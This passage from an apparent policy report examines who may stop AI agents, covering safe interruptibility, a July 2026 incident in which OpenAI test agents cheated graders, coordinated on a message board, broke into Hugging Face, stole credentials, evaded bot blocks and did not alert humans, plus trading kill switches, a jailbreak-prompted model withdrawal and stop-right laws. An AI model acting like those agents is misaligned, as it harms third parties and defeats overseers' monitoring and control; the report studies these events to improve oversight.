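Orseau and Armstrong had already defined safe interruptibility for a single agent, roughly as learning to behave as well as it would have without the interruptions. Training each car separately to meet that standard wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a group. Interruptions must leave the agents able to keep trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from an action must not depend on how often someone interrupts the group.

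Agents that can see one another's actions meet these conditions with a standard method called Q-learning, as long as they keep exploring enough. Agents that see only their own actions can fail, even in a very simple game. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Agent B favours 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in one round out of ten. An operator then starts overriding agent B in 90% of rounds, making it play 1, so it now plays 0 in only one round out of a hundred. Agent A can't see the overrides, so it learns that choosing 0 almost never earns a point.

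The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard their experience from interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores both conditions, but only if the choice to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turned out. If the operator marked steps as interrupted only when they ended in a crash, the agents would discard every crash they experienced and learn that crashes never happen.

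The proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table and can observe the whole situation. Neural networks might learn the interruptions in other ways, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave them to later work. The problem arises only if agents keep learning while deployed or a developer later uses their logs for training. In those cases, the right to stop one agent also gives its holder some power over what the others learn. Adam could deliberately brake in a pattern that taught Bob's car to drive dangerously, but discarding the interrupted steps would protect against that too.

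## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: a stop made by the target

In the off-switch games, the person with the switch knows which agent it controls. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to stop hundreds of agents without knowing whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They attribute about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and the rest to GPT-5.6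 Sol. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way. These agents looked for ways to cheat the program they expected to grade them, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how it worked.

### From the first alert to the last shutdown

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Early warning | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that they needn't stop it |
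| 5–7 July | Early warning | OpenAI takes an internal service that the agents have compromised offline, then resumes the tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Intrusion | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Partial stop | Many agents end at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Containment | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |
| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
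| 19 July, 12:03 | Detection at OpenAI | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Shutdown begins | OpenAI's staff start to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | Attribution | The two companies find that they are investigating the same agents |
| 23–29 July | Final shutdown | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it and a week after Hugging Face ended it.

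### Keeping an agent out without knowing its owner

Hugging Face excluded the agents from its own systems, which is different from shutting them down. Exclusion withdraws something the excluder controls, such as an account or a route into a server, so it doesn't require permission from the agent's owner. Shutdown at source ends the agent itself and requires control of the computers or the model it runs on. If worker B belonged to an outside firm, the company could immediately cut worker B's access to the customer database, but only the firm could shut worker B down.

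Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the two flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The response was slow relative to the agents' speed, since the intrusion began on a Saturday morning and staff locked the agents out on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

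The lockout was only part of what ended the attack. The agents that disappeared on 12 July included its main coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply before Hugging Face acted. They think an outside process probably killed those agents, because the agents hadn't discussed many of them running out of budget at the same time. But OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the remaining agents collecting more credentials from Hugging Face's servers that afternoon and copying private source code early the next morning.

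After the lockout, the agents kept running. One took an error message to mean that a server was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. A lockout also can't retrieve data that an agent has already copied, or protect anyone else's systems.

One of the agents' bases was on Modal, which rents out computing power. Modal's technology chief told Nolan (2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*) that a Modal customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used this service but didn't breach Modal's own platform. Modal could cut off access to the service, but Hugging Face had to ask it to. Neither company could shut down the agents, which were running at OpenAI.

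The providers of commercial AI models held another kind of stop right, which obstructed the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with these models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, ran it on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A company that relies on an outside provider's model to decide when to stop an agent could lose access to that model in the same way during an emergency.

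A mistaken exclusion usually does less harm than a mistaken shutdown. If Hugging Face locks out a legitimate agent, the agent can carry on with its other work. That makes it reasonable for every organisation to have the right to exclude agents from its own systems. The exception is an organisation that the agent can't work without, such as the provider of its language model, because exclusion by that organisation amounts to a shutdown. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it, because a system stopped at one site may keep running at another.

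### The company that could shut them down

OpenAI could end the test runs, revoke the agents' credentials and block access to the models. It had more power than anyone else to stop the agents, and far more evidence about where they came from, but it acted after Hugging Face did.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw forbidden internet access. But in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using a board but advised against stopping the run. Because the run tested hacking skills, hostile activity may have looked like the assigned work. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight,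 some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face had locked out the earlier agents six days before, but that didn't protect OpenAI. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and used keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind. Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left for others to use, as with the queued work that Zhu and Wang describe.

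By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. They had missed another version of the model, which they later found and shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Severe alerts go to staff on call day and night, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

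OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that judgement in hindsight, and the June episode shows that an alert doesn't help if the people who receive it decide to let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is therefore the more important change, because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. It will interrupt some harmless tests, but OpenAI can resume those later. The rule would still fail if staff were sure that a real alert was false.

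OpenAI is also developing tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. It plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

### Vetoes among the agents

The agents had more direct knowledge of the attack than any person did, and many recognised that it was out of bounds. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents posted HOLD, VETO and STOP on the message board, mainly to avoid disrupting one another's work.

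One veto prevented harm. An agent that had found a way to send email wanted to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access. Another agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. A third discovered that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD. These orders worked only when other agents chose to obey them, and they did not halt the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but the others carried on.

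No agent appears to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. The searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If the finding is right, a reporting channel might have let the agents that saw no way to reach anyone contact someone with the power to stop the run, but it would have done little about those that didn't think reporting was their task.

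Agents also persuaded one another to end their own runs. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressing them to try experiments that could cause a crash. One agent agreed to finish early, with a very large budget remaining, after others urged it to sacrifice its run for the group. Nobody had given the recruiters permission to end another agent's run, but they had what Miller and Shapiro call authority, because the other agents did what they urged.

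### What a contact point would have changed

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet realised that they had the same problem. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

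If the two security teams had compared such evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents read its secrets on 19 July, but it was already too late to help Hugging Face. An earlier warning from OpenAI to Hugging Face could have done more. On 10 July, about 19 hours before the agents first obtained internal data, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the message board. If someone at OpenAI had been reading the board and had known whom to call, Hugging Face could have revoked those credentials in time, although the agents might have found others.

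A contact point would also receive false reports, for example from a competitor who wants to stop an agent that is working properly. The recipient should treat a report as a reason to search its own logs. A match like the one on 20 July, when both companies held the same stolen credentials, is much harder to fake than an accusation.

### What agent identifiers would have changed

An agent identifier is a label on each request that shows which organisation runs the agent. With a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the intrusion. But these agents used other people's credentials and sent traffic through other companies' services, so their requests might well have carried no label or someone else's. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and agents then looked for ways around the block. Identifiers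 are more useful for finding the owner of an agent that makes a mistake openly than for tracing one that evades controls.

The message board offers a small example of agents identifying themselves. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 published a key. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same author, but nothing connected the key to a known person or company. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

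The label can help stop an agent only if it leads to someone who can shut that agent down, so a trusted body would need to confirm which organisation holds each key. Even then, an intruder who stole another company's key could make that company's agents appear responsible and get them stopped.

### What a shared stop channel would have changed

A shared stop channel would let one organisation send a stop order to the operators of other organisations' agents. During the attack, Hugging Face would have had to send its order to every operator, because it didn't know which one was responsible. If they had all shut their agents down, a great deal of legitimate work would have stopped. Anyone who could forge such an order could cause the same disruption.

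Under a safer order, operators would only have to keep their agents away from Hugging Face for a few hours. Hugging Face already has the right to exclude agents from its systems, so it would be asking the operators to help enforce that right. Healthy agents would lose access to only one site if the order were false. OpenAI would also have a reason, if the order were true, to check whether any of its agents had been there.

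The channel for stop orders would have to be separate from a company's everyday accounts. During the attack, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a stop order sent there or send a false one.

### A kill switch for sale

CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI on the incident, introduced a product called AI Kill Switch in November 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) says it provides quick control over access to AI models and lays "the foundation for coordinated agent containment" across Falcon, the company's security platform. Coordinated containment of agents is therefore still in development.

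Cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from planning new steps. A company could do this to worker A, but it would still have to revoke worker A's credentials and deal with any merges already queued. Hugging Face couldn't have ended the July attack this way, because the attackers' models ran at OpenAI. If Hugging Face had blocked all access to AI models on its own systems, it might have disabled the ones its staff were using to investigate.

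## Trading algorithms: kill switches held by trader, broker and exchange

Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents it was locking out. A stock exchange rarely has that problem, because it accepts orders only from its members, and each order carries a member's identifier. Many of those orders come from trading algorithms, programs that decide what to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity. Up to three organisations can stop such a program: the firm that runs it, the broker whose identifier it uses, and the exchange. Regulators have spent more than a decade working out what each should control.

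### Why the broker must control its own checks

A trading firm that isn't a member of an exchange can trade there under a broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first, a practice known as naked access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned it with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

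The rule requires the broker to check orders before they reach the exchange, and to block those that look mistaken or exceed a preset credit limit. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may use software from an independent company, but only its own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks "would be policing itself", while the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order. In the database job, the planner has the same conflict of interest if it signs the token of the auditor that checks its work.

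The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) bars a broker from handing control of its risk checks to another broker that uses its market access, even an affiliate. A broker may use checks that an exchange supplies, as long as the broker controls them. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that failed to keep this control and let a trading venue set their financial limits on its own.

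The rule has one narrow exception, which applies when a second broker stands between the first broker and the people trading, and the first receives only the pooled orders of many people. The first broker may then assign some checks, such as the search for market manipulation, to the second by written contract, because the second knows the customers better. The first broker, which stands to lose the money, can't hand over the credit limits and remains responsible for the result.

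### From one order to a whole firm

The European Union gives all three organisations stop rights under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers trading firms and brokers. A firm that uses trading algorithms must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty program.

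According to *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. A firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button that controls them all.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the rules for exchanges.

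| Holder | Smallest stop | Largest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Block one of its own orders | Cancel all its waiting orders everywhere and shut down its algorithms |
| Broker | Block one client's order | Stop all of that client's orders and withdraw its access |
| Exchange | Reject one order | Suspend a member, or halt trading for everyone |

The firm can also stop one algorithm in one share, in one market or for one client, and leave the rest running. A broker's client may pass its access on to its own customers. The broker must then be able to tell one customer's orders from another's, though it needn't know who the customers are.

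An exchange may suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the firm that clears the member's trades, or the regulator. A clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades, may also request a suspension if its own rules allow it. A rival trading firm has no such right. It can complain, but it can't order a healthy algorithm off the market, because the exchange decides whether to act.

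### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It was itself a broker with access to the exchanges, so no separate broker checked its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, SMARS, went wrong. SMARS divided a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market.

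1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The code counted completed trades so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting which had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
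4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending child orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales (sales of shares it didn't own). It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

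In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. These effects on other investors are a good reason for an exchange to have its own right to stop a firm's trading, since the firm may consider only its own losses.

### The warnings and the missing link

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

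When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly trace the problem to SMARS.

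A limit that stopped new orders automatically could have cut the losses greatly. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the fault would have used up the $2 million limit in about a second. But an automatic stop on an account with so many uses might also have interrupted normal trading, so Knight would have needed to separate the sources or choose the limit carefully.

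The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to activate Power Peg as well.

Knight controlled SMARS, and its staff had the right to disconnect it but didn't. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff may also have hesitated because SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted a great deal of legitimate business. But that doesn't justify leaving it connected for 45 minutes while they searched for the cause.

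Knight gave its automatic stop, by contrast, too little authority. Its position limit could not block the firm's orders, although one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a desk accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't review its other controls.

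The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### What a stop leaves behind

When Knight stopped sending orders, it still owned the unwanted positions. The EU's kill function wouldn't remove such positions either, because it cancels only orders that haven't yet led to a trade. EU rules also require exchanges to be able to undo completed trades when an exchange's own systems malfunction, but that wouldn't help a firm whose own software had failed.

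A stop can cause a loss even when the algorithm is working correctly. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell $10 million of futures on the same shares, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. After the purchase, someone stops the algorithm, which blocks all new orders, including the futures sale. If prices then fall by 2%, the firm loses $200,000 that the futures would have offset.

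The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. In its answer on the kill function, ESMA suggests gradual procedures for the same reason. For example, a firm might first block trades that increase its risk while allowing those that reduce it.

Halting a whole market can cause this problem for many firms at once. Exchanges use automatic halts, often called circuit breakers, when prices move too sharply. A firm that can't sell on a halted exchange may sell something similar on one that is still open. If enough firms do this, prices fall there too and may trigger another halt.

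Falling prices can spread quickly between linked markets. On 6 May 2010, US prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, and the SEC warned that an error in a few securities could spread in the same way. That episode isn't evidence that halts do more harm than good, and a halt gives people time to find a fault and cancel mistaken orders. The European Commission requires exchanges to test their automatic halts, monitor them continuously and have a procedure for overriding them by hand.

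### Preventing wrong stops and deciding who restarts

The exchange's power to cancel a member's waiting orders applies in three situations:

- The member asks because it can't cancel the orders itself.
- The exchange's list of orders contains erroneous duplicates.
- The exchange or the regulator has suspended the member.

Exchanges must publish their policies on suspensions and cancellations, so members know in advance what could get them stopped, but exchanges may keep the exact settings of their circuit breakers private.

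A trading firm's checks are supposed to distinguish unusual orders from dangerous ones. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls the two responses soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is close to a limit, but the trader can go ahead, preferably after an active step such as re-entering the details. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader can't get around it by changing the limit or splitting the order into smaller ones.

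A hard block can be wrong. The European Commission lets a firm send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk managers check it and a designated person authorises it. The exception applies only to that trade.

Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat its strategy. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables it, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on.

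A client suspended by its broker can't resume trading through that broker by restarting its algorithm, because all its orders must pass the broker's checks. In seL4, by contrast, one overseer can lift a suspension that another imposed.

After a disruption, an exchange must be able to resume trading within about two hours. Before members connect new software, they have to test how it handles trading resuming during the day. They also test "cancel on disconnect", under which the exchange cancels a member's waiting orders if its connection fails. This protects a firm that can no longer manage its orders, but a network fault can also cancel orders that had nothing wrong with them.

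### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Firms now have most of the required controls, but responsibility for them is sometimes unclear. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money and judged the pre-trade checks adequate at all ten. But some firms hadn't clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, some lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA asked two firms to confirm formally that they will meet the requirements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

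ESMA reached a similar conclusion from an EU-wide exercise that followed a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built checks into their trading, but the way they set up and governed those checks was "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but several of its recommendations address weaknesses like Knight's. ESMA recommends that firms compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that a program stuck in a loop can't exceed what the customer asked for. It also recommends that firms retest an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch.

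EU rules require both the trader and an independent risk-control team to monitor an algorithm in real time, with alerts within five seconds. ESMA doesn't count the head of the trading desk as independent of its traders. An IT department, the kind of team Knight had mainly relied on, doesn't qualify either, because ESMA doesn't think it has the power and tools to challenge the traders.

Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers* reports that ESMA sent the European Commission draft rules on market-wide halts. The rules would make exchanges' practices more consistent and specify what exchanges must disclose.

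These reviews give more information about whether controls exist than about their error rates. ESMA expects firms to count how often each check is triggered, but its briefing doesn't include totals or the share of blocked orders that were legitimate. The trading rules therefore offer a tested way to divide authority, but not the error rates needed to show that each holder's limits are set correctly.

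### What carries over to AI agents

Several parties can safely hold stop rights over one agent if the rights differ in scope and each holder has its own reason to use them. In the database job, the planner could cancel worker A's task, the company's security team could revoke worker A's credentials, and the database's operator could refuse all deletions. Each could still act if the others failed, and each would rely on different evidence, as a trading firm, broker and exchange do. Letting all three shut worker A down on a weak suspicion would be risky, because their wrong stops would add up, as in the earlier calculation for five overseers.

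The check on child orders could be applied almost unchanged to worker A's deletions. If the employee expects about 500 duplicates, the database could count the deletions and refuse any beyond, say, 600 until a named employee has looked at them. Like the counter Knight lacked, this would catch a runaway process without anyone needing to know the cause. It wouldn't catch 300 wrong deletions, because detecting those takes more than comparing two totals.

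Once a year, an EU trading firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must also keep its monitoring staff reachable by exchanges and regulators at all times, and test the contact procedures for out-of-hours emergencies. Similar contact arrangements might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations sooner in July 2026.

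A company that hires an outside agent could also write into the contract a right to suspend the agent without the provider's consent. ESMA says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to do this. An agent reached through A2A may refuse to cancel a task, so the company would still need its own way to cut off access.

Trading firms already use AI to generate signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set their limits. But the final check is still on an order's price and size, and it doesn't require anyone to know how the AI produced the signal.

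Every order on an exchange must pass through it in a standard form, and the exchange can refuse it. AI agents in general have no such checkpoint. An agent can send emails, edit files, rent computers and call other agents, and no single organisation handles all of those actions. A company can build a gate like Khan's for its own tools, but it can't make the rest of the internet use it. A shared gate would also need a standard description of each action and a reliable record of who is responsible for it, both of which an exchange has in place before it receives any orders.

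## Governments and companies: who may order an AI system stopped

A stock exchange can cut off one member because every order carries the identifier of the member that placed it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two AI models, but Anthropic had no way to tell which users those were, so it cut off everyone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. According to Perez, Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

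Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order under the laws that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers that day.

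The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The government cited national security and a demonstrated jailbreak, a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but gave no specific finding. Its concern is easy to infer. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from the public, so a jailbreak that worked widely would have given anyone something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic had also conceded that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a general one eventually. The government might not have had proof of harm until an attack occurred.

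Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. Before the release, the company, the US and UK governments and outside organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a general jailbreak. Anthropic argued that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical facts.

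Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the evidence, because the government kept its case private and Anthropic was judging its own product with a lot of money at stake. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good answer to the demonstration, but the same technique might still have extracted something worse. The objection about process is easier to assess, because a company can't correct or contest a fault if nobody will describe it in writing.

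Access returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez thinks current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged return, with evidence required along the way.

### How a narrow order became a total stop

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the US directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't separate its users by nationality and had little time to learn how. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. EU trading firms have to know which client is behind each trading order to avoid the same problem.

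*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would make a narrower stop possible next time, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect proof of citizenship from all of them in advance. The checks also work poorly for agents such as Worker A, which has no nationality. It sends its requests through the company's account, and the employee who ordered the job, the engineer who maintains the agent and the manager who reads the results may be citizens of three different countries.

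Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not describe what happened to agents that were partway through a task. If worker A had been halfway through a merge on Fable 5 that evening, its next request would have returned an error, and the database would have been left with no record of the customer whose old records worker A had just deleted. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an agent set up to switch automatically could have continued, though perhaps with a model that nobody had tested on that task.

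Stopping a model stops every agent that depends on it, whatever each one is doing, so the withdrawal could also have reduced safety. If the auditor had run on Fable 5 and worker A on a cheaper model, the withdrawal would have removed the auditor and left worker A deleting records unsupervised.

### Stop rights under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the right to stop an AI system among the people who oversee it, the organisation that uses it and public authorities. The overseers and the organisation have this right only for "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A system that removes duplicate customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

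*Article 14* of the Act, on human oversight, requires a provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which in the example above would mean finishing or reversing the merge. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities.

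National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can go further. Under the Act's *Article 79*, an authority that suspects such a risk first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Other countries' authorities and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model like Fable 5 restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first start a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

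| Holder | Right or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseers (Article 14) | Interrupt a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system | The same dates |
| National authority (Article 79) | Require correction, withdrawal or recall, then impose it | 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission (Article 93) | Request that a general-purpose model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |

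The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. They had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Until the high-risk rules apply, an authority can't order a system off the market for lacking a stop button.

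Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may resume. The first two criticisms apply more to Article 14 than to Article 26, which names the deployer and sets a vague threshold. Neither article contains a rule on resuming.

One provision covers high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can veto the action. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

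### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the federal government an explicit right to stop AI systems. It would require large developers to maintain the means to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

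The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the right to order any of these steps, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
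- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response would have to be proportionate. The developer would preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check that it had. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

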